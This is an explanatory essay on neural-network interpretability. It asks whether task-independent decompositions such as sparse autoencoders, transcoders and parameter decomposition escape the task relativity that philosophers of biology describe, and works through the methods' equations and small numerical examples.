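# Task-independent decompositions of neural networks and whether they escape task relativity

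## What task relativity is and what escaping it would require

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network can, for example, predict the next word of a text or label an image. Nobody specifies what each weight is for, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training. Most interpretability researchers begin their explanations by splitting the network into parts, which is called decomposition, and then describe what each part does.

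The older way to find a neural network's parts is to choose a behaviour and look for whatever produces it. Several newer methods try to avoid that choice. Sparse dictionary learning splits a layer's activations, parameter decomposition splits the weights, and some researchers work from the weights alone, without running the network on any input. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades that how a system divides into parts depends on which behaviour one is explaining, which is a general reason to doubt that these methods can succeed. This dependence is called task relativity.

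The human heart is a simple example. A physiologist explaining how the heart pumps blood will list its four chambers, the muscular walls that squeeze them, and the valves that stop the blood from running backwards. A physiologist explaining how the heart keeps time needs a different list, which leaves out the valves. It starts with the sinoatrial node, a small patch of pacemaker cells in the wall of the right atrium that fire rhythmically on their own. It then includes the atrioventricular node, which delays the signal for about a tenth of a second so that the upper chambers can empty before the lower ones contract, and the conducting fibres that spread the signal through the lower walls.

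These lists not only select different parts but also divide the same tissue differently. In the pumping explanation, the wall of the right atrium is one part, a sheet of muscle. The timing explanation separates the pacemaker patch from the rest of that wall, which someone interested only in pumping has no reason to do. Using single cells as the parts would cover both explanations, but each explanation would then have billions of items and would hardly explain anything.

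### Where the philosophical argument comes from

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the standard account of functions. It argues that naming a thing's function explains what the larger system can do, whereas earlier philosophers had mostly assumed that it explains why the thing is there. Analysing a capacity means breaking it into simpler capacities and showing how they combine, in an order one could draw as a flow chart. A part *x* has the function of doing φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* does ψ, if *x* can do φ in *s* and the analysis adequately explains ψ partly by citing that ability. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds true without qualification only because everyone already has the circulation of the blood in mind. Cummins remarks that if a psychologist explained some mental disposition by the heart's steady thump, it would not even sound odd to call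 the heart a noise-maker.

Task relativity is less of a problem for a fixed list of parts than it may seem. Cummins's own illustration is an assembly line on which each worker or machine has a task. If the line makes several products, a worker's skill may be that worker's function with respect to one product and irrelevant to another. The functions vary with the product, but the stations stay the same. Whether a part belongs to a system can also depend on what is being analyzed. Cummins notes that glial cells are part of the brain, but whether they are part of the nervous system depends on whether they figure in an analysis of how the body responds to stimuli and coordinates movement. A researcher could accept all of this and still hope for a single list of parts that can be used to explain anything the system does.

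The more damaging claim is that the boundaries of the parts also change with the phenomenon being explained. In *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, the biologist Kauffman (1971) discussed explanations that divide a system into parts, and argued that the search for them is more reasoned than the usual stories of sudden insight suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) credits Kauffman with first stating that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and calls this a "consequential truism". As a result, relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism.

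In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, the philosopher Craver (2001) joined this idea to Cummins's account, again using the heart as the example. The heart makes noise and gives off heat, neither of which matters to circulation, though either may matter to some other mechanism, such as the regulation of body temperature. One can also describe the heart without mentioning anything outside it, by saying that it contracts. On Craver's account, even this description settles the boundaries of a mechanism, because the activity it picks out is the one whose mechanism one then looks for inside the organ. Someone who starts from "it contracts" will find different things inside the heart than someone who starts from "it fires at regular intervals".

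Craver put the point more strongly in a later chapter, *Functions and Mechanisms*: "The world does not come prechunked into mechanisms". One can always slice or cube a body into pieces, but telling working parts from mere pieces requires a principle for deciding which cuts matter. For Craver, that principle comes from the behaviour under study. Investigators who choose different behaviours may divide a system into entirely different parts, a claim for which Craver cites Kauffman and the philosopher William Wimsatt.

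Craver treats it as an empirical matter which entities exist and which of them make a difference to a given behaviour, and holds that the causal structure of the world allows only some perspectives to fit. Craver's main example, the NMDA receptor, also gives some support to the opposing view. The receptor is a protein channel in nerve cells that lets calcium in when it has bound the transmitter glutamate and the cell is already active. Neuroscientists cite it in explaining spatial memory, and they have proposed roles for it in chronic pain, Huntington's disease and programmed cell death. It is the same part with the same boundaries in all of these explanations, so at least some parts stay the same when the question changes.

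Other definitions of a part do not mention any behaviour of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers count as a part any cluster whose members interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the system. Stuart Glennan proposed a stricter standard, that it should be possible in principle to take a part out and study its properties in another context. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be too strict for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. If a method could find pieces of a network that met either standard, their boundaries would depend partly on the network and not only on the investigator's question. Whether networks contain such pieces is an empirical question.

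### The pieces of a network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a grid of weights *W* (a weight matrix), then usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The resulting list, called the layer's activation, changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Olah's informal 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. The comparison helps explain why decomposition seems unavoidable. Nobody can understand a network by trying every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The weights are a finite description of the network, but a single weight only fixes how strongly one activation affects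 another, so it means little until one knows what the two activations represent. Someone who reverse engineers a program first has to divide its memory into variables, and Olah concludes that one has to break activations into independently understandable pieces in the same way.

The obvious candidates are neurons, the single entries of an activation vector. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many, which Olah calls polysemantic, do not. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, a network can store five features in a two-dimensional layer by giving them directions 72 degrees apart, like the points of a pentagon. Reading along one feature's direction returns that feature's full strength, plus about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of the strength of each neighbour. If few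 features are present at once, a later step that discards small and negative values can remove most of this interference. No single neuron corresponds to any one of the five features, so listing the neurons would not identify any of them.

Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define, and wants a definition that separates a car detector from a detector of both cars and cats, which looks like an arbitrary mixture. But whether the mixture is arbitrary may depend on the task. A detector that responds to both cars and cats might be the right part to use in explaining how a driving system decides when to brake.

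Weights raise a similar difficulty. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one and consists of a direction to read, *v*, and a direction to write, *u*. Given an activation *x*, it measures how much of *v* the activation contains and outputs that much of *u*. In symbols, (*uv*ᵀ)*x* = (*v*·*x*)*u*. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, which makes them attractive as building blocks, but the sum is never unique once the matrix has rank two or more. For example, the two-by-two matrix that copies its input unchanged is the sum of a piece that copies the horizontal direction and a piece that copies the vertical. It is also the sum of two pieces that copy the two diagonals. Nothing in the matrix makes one sum more correct than the other. A matrix has no natural units apart from its individual entries, and a large model has billions of those.

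Researchers test whether a part matters by ablation, which means removing the part or scaling it down, running the network again and checking whether the output changes. They can remove a part by setting its value to zero, replacing the value with its average over many inputs, or substituting the value it takes on some other input. These methods are not equivalent, because setting a value to zero may push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. A large change in the output is then weak evidence of what the part normally does.

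### Circuit discovery, the task-first method

Circuit discovery starts with a behaviour, such as a language model completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The researcher writes many prompts of that form and chooses a metric for how well the model does, commonly the score it gives to "Mary" minus the score it gives to "John". The researcher then ablates one unit after another, such as a neuron or an attention head (a component that moves information between words), and records how far the metric falls. The circuit consists of the units whose removal substantially lowers the metric and the connections between them. As a check, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and sees whether the behaviour remains.

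Physiologists establish what belongs to a mechanism in much the same way. Craver counts a component as relevant to a behaviour if intervening on the component changes the behaviour and intervening on the behaviour changes the component. Ablating a unit tests the first condition. To test the second, a researcher can switch the behaviour on and off by changing the prompt and see whether the unit changes.

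The choice of task enters a circuit analysis at several points, and the metric is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a unit raises the scores of all names because the sentence calls for a name at that point, not a verb. If it raises "Mary" and "John" equally, it doesn't change the difference between their scores, so a circuit based on that difference leaves it out. Had the researcher measured the probability of "Mary" alone, the circuit would probably have included the unit. Both metrics are valid, but the first suits a question about how the model chooses between two names, and the second a question about how it produces the right word.

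In this form, circuit discovery is relative in the same way as the assembly line. The network's architecture provides the units, and the task only selects among them. When researchers instead search for directions in activation space that matter for the chosen behaviour, the decomposition depends more heavily on the task, because the task shapes the parts as well as selecting them.

Researchers want to avoid task relativity for two reasons. First, nobody has a list of the tasks a large network performs. A model trained on a broad sample of text has learned whatever helped it predict that text, and a method that starts from a behaviour can only be applied to behaviours somebody has thought of. This is a serious limitation when the purpose is to find out whether a model does something unexpected. Second, parts found for one task may not suit another. The units in a circuit for choosing between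 names, for example, may not be the right ones for explaining arithmetic. If each new behaviour needs new parts, the results never add up to an account of the whole network.

### Three things "independent" can mean

A claim that some decomposition is task-independent can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Independence of procedure means that nobody names a behaviour before running the decomposition. A set of prompts or a metric that a researcher picked to bring out one particular behaviour would count against it. Readers can check for this by reading the method carefully, without running an experiment. The requirement is very easy to meet. Cutting a heart into one-centimetre cubes meets it, as does writing a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces along randomly chosen directions, though no one would expect either to yield working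 parts.

Independence of result means that a method finds the same parts when the data, the loss (the penalty that the method tries to make small), the sparsity or the size settings change within reason. It would be undermined if a second run, with sensibly changed settings, produced parts with no close counterpart in the first. Deciding which changes are reasonable takes judgement. Exchanging one broad sample of web text for another should not change the parts, but a language model could reasonably look different when the only inputs are chess games. Matching parts between runs also takes judgement. If one part in the first run appears as two narrower parts in the second, a researcher has to decide whether that counts as agreement, and a generous matching rule can make almost any two runs look alike.

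The most demanding sense is independence of use, which means that parts found once should serve to explain any behaviour someone asks about later, without being redrawn. The fair test is to fix the parts, let someone else choose a behaviour, and then try to explain it by selecting from those parts. The parts fail if the explanation works only after some of them are split, if removing the selected parts leaves the behaviour intact, or if nearly every part is needed. A plain list of all the weights fails in this last way, because it can explain any behaviour in principle but doesn't simplify anything. A few successes cannot establish independence of use, since it is a claim about every later behaviour, but successes on behaviours far from anything the method's designers had in mind should count for more.

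Independence of procedure does not imply either of the two stronger senses. When a heart is cut into cubes, shifting the grid by half a centimetre changes every cube, and no set of cubes matches the pacemaker patch. The two stronger senses do not imply each other either. The division of a layer into neurons is stable because the architecture fixes it, yet polysemantic neurons make poor parts for many explanations. Conversely, two research groups might arrive at different sets of parts and each be able to explain whatever behaviour anyone proposed, much as two programmers can build the same software from different subroutines. Disagreement between runs would show that neither set of parts is the only correct one, but whether either set helps explain a new behaviour would still have to be tested.

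## How sparse dictionaries split activations without naming a task

Sparse dictionary learning starts from a large sample of text, without singling out a behaviour to explain. A researcher runs the network on the text, records the activation that one layer produces at each word, and searches for a list of directions, the dictionary, such that a few of them added together come close to any given activation. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength on each input, a latent. Without sparsity, the requirement that only a few latents are active at once, infinitely many dictionaries would fit the activations equally well. Sparsity narrows down the candidates, as the chosen behaviour does in circuit discovery.

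### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy its input through a wide middle layer in which most entries are zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the type of network behind current language models. The activations came from the 512 neurons of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. The team ran the model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and sampled 250 tokens from each. Training used just over 8 billion of the resulting 10 billion activations, shuffled so that each batch mixed many passages.

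The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths *f*, one for each latent:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

Each row of the matrix *E* measures how far the activation points in one direction. The offset *b* is subtracted from every activation, *c* raises or lowers the threshold of each latent, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

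The directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the dictionary. Training adjusts all these values to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over the sample:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active latents multiplied by a weight λ that the analyst sets. Every direction has length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Researchers usually care about L0, the number of latents active on an input, but this count changes in jumps, so training has no gradient to follow. A TopK autoencoder avoids the problem by keeping only the *k* largest strengths and setting the rest to zero, so the analyst fixes the number of active latents directly.

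Some latents stop responding to anything during training. Bricken and colleagues checked for such latents four times and reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

The loss does not depend on what the network does with the activation afterwards, so a dictionary could in theory capture patterns in the text that the network never uses. It also means that the network's output can serve as a separate check on the dictionary. One latent studied by Bricken and colleagues responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they ablated it, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They had picked this latent because it was easy to analyse, so the result shows that the method can find parts the network uses, but not how often it does.

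The method also found latents nobody had thought to look for. One responded mainly to base64 strings that would decode into ordinary text. Base64 encodes arbitrary data with 64 printable characters, and to most readers it looks like random letters and digits.

### A worked example

Suppose a two-dimensional layer has a dictionary of three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.50, 0.87) and *d*₃ = (−0.50, −0.87). The encoder measures along the same three directions, with every offset at zero. If the network produces the activation (−1.2, 1.6), the encoder's measurements are −1.20, 1.99 and −0.79. ReLU sets the two negative measurements to zero, so only the second latent is active, at a strength of 1.99.

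The decoder multiplies *d*₂ by 1.99, which gives (−0.99, 1.72). This differs from the activation by 0.21 in the first coordinate and 0.12 in the second, so the squared error is 0.057, about 1.4 per cent of the activation's squared length.

Strengths of 2.12 on *d*₂ and 0.28 on *d*₃ rebuild the activation exactly, apart from rounding, but they add up to 2.40. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.256 for the single latent and 0.240 for the pair, so training would favour the pair. With λ at 0.5, the losses are 1.05 and 1.20, so training would favour the single latent.

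The encoder could produce the pair only if it measured along different directions from the decoder's. Bricken and colleagues let the two sets of directions differ, and found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which kept the latents from being confused with one another.

The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. Finding the fewest directions that combine to give an activation exactly is a hard computational problem, and the encoder only approximates a solution in one step.

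### What each variant reproduces

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how the network computed it. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrates this with the Arabic example. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" doesn't explain how it does so, because the feature could depend only on the alphabet or also on grammar.

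Transcoders address this by reproducing a computation instead of a state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda presented them in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) as a way to trace circuits through MLPs, where an autoencoder's direction typically combines very many neurons, each with its own threshold. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input through a wider layer in which few latents are active. The formulas are nearly the same as the autoencoder's, but the reconstruction loss compares the prediction with the MLP's output.

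Each transcoder latent reads one direction and writes one direction. The link between a latent in one layer and a latent in a later layer therefore has two parts. The first depends on how well the direction the earlier latent writes lines up with the direction the later latent reads, and it is the same for every input. The second depends on how active the earlier latent is. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

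In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also write to the MLP outputs of later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built these for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. Each latent reads the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result, at one layer. The prediction for the third layer's MLP, for example, adds up contributions from latents in all three layers so far:

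*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *a*₁ holds the strengths of the first layer's latents and *D*₁₃ holds the directions they write to the third layer's output. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers. Its sparsity penalty uses the tanh function, which rises and then levels off, so a strongly active latent adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active latents. A latent that writes to several layers can replace a chain of near copies, which can simplify a circuit considerably. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) applies the same approach to ESM2, a model of protein sequences.

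A researcher can train any of these dictionaries before choosing a behaviour to study. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the invented organisation's acronym with "DAG". They then traced the active latents and found three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", leading to latents that promote the right letter in the right position. They had trained the dictionary without any acronym task in mind, so this is one success of the kind that independence of use requires.

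Cross-layer transcoders also leave a large part of the network unexplained. They replace the MLPs but keep attention, which moves information between words, fixed as it was on the prompt. When a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The traced circuit shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that the model then predicted it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

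### The hope for a complete and unique list

Early work on sparse autoencoders aimed to recover features that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, rather than just a convenient description. According to the superposition hypothesis, a small network roughly simulates a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, there is already a definite list of features for dictionary learning to recover. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that the method would return with a dictionary of unlimited size. They suggested that smaller dictionaries represent the same features more coarsely, because they saw latents split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew.

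They had some evidence that the features were more than a by-product of one training run. They trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights, then trained a separate dictionary on its activations. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the most similar latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons, matched the same way.

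In the strongest version of the hope, a dictionary would be complete as well as correct. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* sets out two assumptions this requires. The first is that the network's whole computation consists of operations on directions in activation space. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand on its own. If both hold, a large enough dictionary fully describes the model, and a safety researcher could in principle check it entry by entry for dangerous features.

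Leask, Bussmann and colleagues later defined this goal precisely in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A canonical set would settle a large part of the question about task relativity, because everyone would have to start from the same parts whatever they wanted to explain. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and doubted that autoencoders find such a set.

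Despite their conjecture, Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They also allowed that there might be no "correct number of features". For example, if a network represented the days of the week as positions around a circle, seven directions could cover the circle roughly and seventy could cover it finely, and neither number would be correct.

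A dictionary of unlimited size could give every activation in the sample its own latent. It would then reproduce each activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, but it would explain nothing. The DeepMind researcher's essay takes this problem from Leo Gao's work at OpenAI. The researcher also doubts that every useful variable has a meaning that can be stated in terms of the text. In an ordinary program, for example, a loop counter has a clear role in the computation but may correspond to nothing in the input or output. Someone who studied such a variable by looking at the texts that activate it would probably find it uninterpretable.

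### What the analyst sets before training

The procedure for training a dictionary doesn't depend on a task, but the analyst still has to make other choices. The main ones for the one-layer transformer and the two models with cross-layer transcoders appear below.

| Setting | Bricken and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text sample | 40 million passages from the Pile | A broad sample of text |
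| Activations read | The MLP's 512 neurons | The residual stream at every layer with an MLP |
| Target of reconstruction | The same activations | The MLP outputs of the same and later layers |
| Sparsity penalty | L1, weighted by λ | tanh, with a weight and a steepness to set |
| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 latents | 300,000 to 10 million latents (18-layer model) or 30 million (Haiku) |

Whoever trains the dictionary also has to choose the threshold function, the number of training steps, the learning rate, any rule for resetting inactive latents, and the random starting weights. The form of the dictionary is a choice too. All these methods assume that each latent is a single direction with a strength of zero or more, and that the contributions of the latents add up.

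Researchers must also decide which finished dictionary to use. Bricken and colleagues wanted a single measure for this and tried the total information needed to describe the data using the dictionary. This measure did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the latents were. They relied instead on several signs, including the reconstruction loss, how often latents were active, and whether the latents made sense to a person inspecting them.

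### The mismatch in functional form

A dictionary can reproduce a network's activations accurately and still compute them in a different way. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that transcoders and similar methods describe a network with functions of a different form from its own, which makes the description hard to relate to the network's weights. As a result, they say, it is difficult to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour precisely, or to predict what the network will do on a different kind of data. They offer parameter decomposition as an alternative, so they have an interest in the objection, but the objection does not depend on their method working.

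Suppose a layer doubles a number, and every number in the sample lies between 0 and 1. A lookup table with a hundred entries would match the layer almost perfectly on the sample, but it couldn't predict that the layer outputs 10 for an input of 5.

The complaint about form applies less fully to transcoders, because a transcoder is itself a wide MLP and performs the same kind of arithmetic as the part it replaces. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a simple encoder partly because it resembles an MLP. They worried that more powerful algorithms might recover features that the network itself could not access from its activations. A stronger objection is that the transcoder's weights are new. Its latents are not made out of particular weights in the original network, so finding an important latent does not show where in those weights the computation happens.

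Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a cross-layer transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the network's and fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a related failure in a small logical model whose true workings are known. The transcoder could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties could encourage it to do so. For example, if a network first works out whether A and B are both true and a later layer combines the result with C, a latent in the first layer could check A, B and C at once and write the answer directly to the later layer's output. The traced circuit would then leave out the intermediate step that the network relied on.

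Defenders of these methods can reply that a dictionary only has to be a useful approximation. Ameisen and colleagues use theirs as a stand-in for the model to form hypotheses, which they then test on the model itself. When they replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of cases. The figure excludes tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not inflate it. To study a single prompt, they add the remaining errors back in, which guarantees that the outputs match exactly whether or not the mechanism is right.

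The researchers tested the proposed mechanisms by strengthening or suppressing groups of latents and comparing the effects with the circuit's predictions. The effects generally went in the predicted direction, and the predictions were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. On one disguised request for malicious software, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, the errors accounted for almost everything at the disguised words, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The approximation is therefore good enough to suggest hypotheses about many prompts, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a model has no dangerous mechanism of a given kind.

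In a later comment on the essay, its author concludes that autoencoders are useful mainly for approximation and exploration, and much less for finding the model's "ground truth" variables. Leask and colleagues reach a similar view and advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and use whichever best suits the task. That is sensible advice for someone with a particular problem, but it gives up some of the independence that made the method attractive, because the task now helps determine which dictionary, and therefore which parts, the researcher uses.

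## How parameter decomposition splits weights without naming a task

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, so each part has a definite place in the network, unlike a dictionary's latent. As in dictionary learning, researchers start from a broad sample of inputs without choosing a behaviour. They look for parts that add up to the weights, where the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

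The approach assumes that much of a network is unused on any given input, and Braun and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A rank-one piece of a weight matrix responds to a single direction, so it outputs zero if the activation has no component in that direction. A piece may also feed a neuron that is inactive on that input, so its output goes no further. Either way, removing the piece would not change the network's output on that input. If a network used everything it had learned on every input, it would have no separable parts for this method to find.

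Circuit discovery also removes pieces of a network and measures how the output changes, but only for one behaviour. Parameter decomposition compares the network's complete output before and after the removal. For a language model, this means the probabilities of all possible next tokens at every position in a broad sample of text. Researchers don't have to name a behaviour, but the parts they find still depend on what the network does with that sample.

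### Three versions of the method

Dan Braun and four co-authors proposed the attribution-based method in January 2025. It required that the parts sum to the original weights, that the network need as few of them as possible on each input, and that each part be simple. As Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, each part held a value for every weight in the network. For each input, the method scored the parts by importance, ran the network with only the *k* highest-scoring parts, and trained those parts to reproduce the original output. A penalty pushed the parts' matrices towards low rank, so that each part would read from and write to only a few directions.

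Each part was as large as the network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the network's memory. The analyst also had to choose *k* in advance. Even in toy models, the method found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings.

Another weakness was that the scores came from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change and can misjudge the effect of removing a part completely. Suppose an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one word. A small change to the part responsible hardly affects the head, so the gradient is close to zero, but removing the part might shift the head's attention to other words.

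Bushnaq and colleagues addressed these problems with their stochastic method in June 2025. They replaced the network-sized parts with rank-one subcomponents, each belonging to a single weight matrix. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers to store, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. They also replaced the gradient scores and the fixed *k* with a small network for each subcomponent, trained to predict how far the subcomponent could be scaled down on a given input. They then scaled the subcomponents down by random amounts and checked the output.

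The attribution-based and stochastic methods produced different decompositions of one toy network, which computes a simple function of each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons. Both methods split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 parts, one for each input. The attribution-based method also split the output weight matrix into about 100 parts, but the stochastic method split it into 50 subcomponents that tended to be active together whatever the input, so they amounted to one large part.

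Bushnaq and colleagues consider the stochastic result more accurate, partly because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen *k*. Their explanation is plausible, but two methods with much the same aims still divided the same small network differently. The researchers had not known beforehand which answer to expect for that matrix, so they had no ground truth to decide between the two results.

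Braun and colleagues designed the adversarial method of May 2026 for language models. They had found that random removals missed faults in decompositions of larger networks, so they added a search for the most damaging removals. They also added a penalty on subcomponents that the network needs very often, because otherwise one subcomponent can combine two unrelated mechanisms.

Local loss landscape decomposition, by Brianna Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), is a variant that uses gradients. For each input, it takes the gradient of a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output. The gradient's entry for each weight shows how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. As Bushnaq and colleagues summarise it, the method looks for low-rank parts from which a sparse combination can rebuild each gradient. This resembles dictionary learning applied to gradients. The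 method shares the weakness of gradient scores, since it measures the effect of small changes and does not test what happens when a part is removed.

### Subcomponents and the remainder

The adversarial method writes each weight matrix as a sum of *C* subcomponents and a remainder:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent reads the direction *v* and writes the direction *u*. The analyst chooses the number of subcomponents, *C*, which can be larger than the number of rows or columns in the matrix. Each feature in superposition can therefore have its own subcomponent.

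The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to the original matrix. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have any rank, and it could perform a large part of the computation. To prevent this, Braun and colleagues treat Δ as unnecessary to the network. They test whether the output is preserved when they remove Δ and penalise its size during training.

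### Predicting what the network needs

A separate network, the causal importance network, gives every subcomponent a value *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. If *g* is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent has to stay at full strength, while a value of 0.95 would allow a reduction of up to 5 per cent.

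In the stochastic method, the predictor for each subcomponent receives one number, the amount of *v* in the activation. That number may not be enough, because whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what later layers do with its output. In the adversarial method, one large network takes the activations entering all the matrices, including those at later words in the text, and predicts every value at once. For the language model of 67 million weights, Braun and colleagues used a predictor network with eight transformer layers. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has.

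A predictor this large might do some of the computing itself. Parameter decomposition limits this risk by using *g* only as the lowest strength that a test may give a subcomponent, not as the subcomponent's actual strength.

The actual strength is called the mask, *m*:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that the importance network does not control. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 whatever *r* is. If *g* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, the mask is 0.65. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r*, so the subcomponent can take any strength from nothing to full. The network then runs on the masked matrix:

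*W′* = *m*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *m*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *m*꜀*u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ + *n*Δ

The remainder has its own mask *n*, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The masks differ from token to token, so the network uses slightly different weights at each position in the text. If the importance values are right, the network's output should stay almost the same for every permitted choice of masks.

### Random and worst-case masks

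Infinitely many masks are permitted, so training can test only a sample. One approach draws *r* at random, which covers the typical case but can miss rare combinations that do much more damage.

Suppose a network has 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents. Fifty each add 0.1 to some word's score and the other 50 each subtract 0.1, so at full strength they cancel out. Random masks leave most of the cancellation in place, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. Keeping all the subcomponents that add and removing all those that subtract would move it by 5, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

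Braun and colleagues therefore train a second set of *r* values to make the output as wrong as possible, while training the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the error. They also keep the random masks, mainly because training could otherwise stall early on.

An unrestricted search would reject some correct decompositions. In a network with superposition, idle mechanisms add a little interference to the output, which usually cancels out, as in the example. An optimiser that could choose new masks for every text could always line up the interference in one direction. Braun and colleagues want to detect faults that recur across many inputs, so they limit how closely the masks can fit any one text. During training, the same *r* values carry over from one batch of text to the next, with only three adjustments per batch. For evaluation, they use new values for each batch but apply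 the same ones to every text in it.

### The five loss terms

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms. Below, *y* is the original output, *y′* is the output with masked weights, and *D* is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The importance and frequency terms are summed over all subcomponents and averaged over all tokens. *S* is the sum of one subcomponent's *g*ᵖ over every token in the batch, and *N* is the number of weights in the matrices.

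| Term | Formula | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reconstruction | *D*(*y*, *y′*), with *r* chosen to make it large | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | *D*(*y*, *y′*), with *r* drawn evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of *g*ᵖ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Sum of *g*ᵖ × log₂(1 + *S*) | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Sum of the squared entries of every Δ, divided by *N* | 10,000,000 |

The two reconstruction terms push importance values up, because a subcomponent with a value of 1 is never removed. Training on these terms alone could give every subcomponent a value of 1 on every input. The importance term pushes the values down, so a subcomponent keeps a high value only on inputs where removing it would damage the output.

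The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When *p* is 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum, which makes the early stages easier to optimise. By the time *p* reaches 0.4, the same importance adds about 0.4, so the penalty for a small value is closer to that for a large one, and the sum comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

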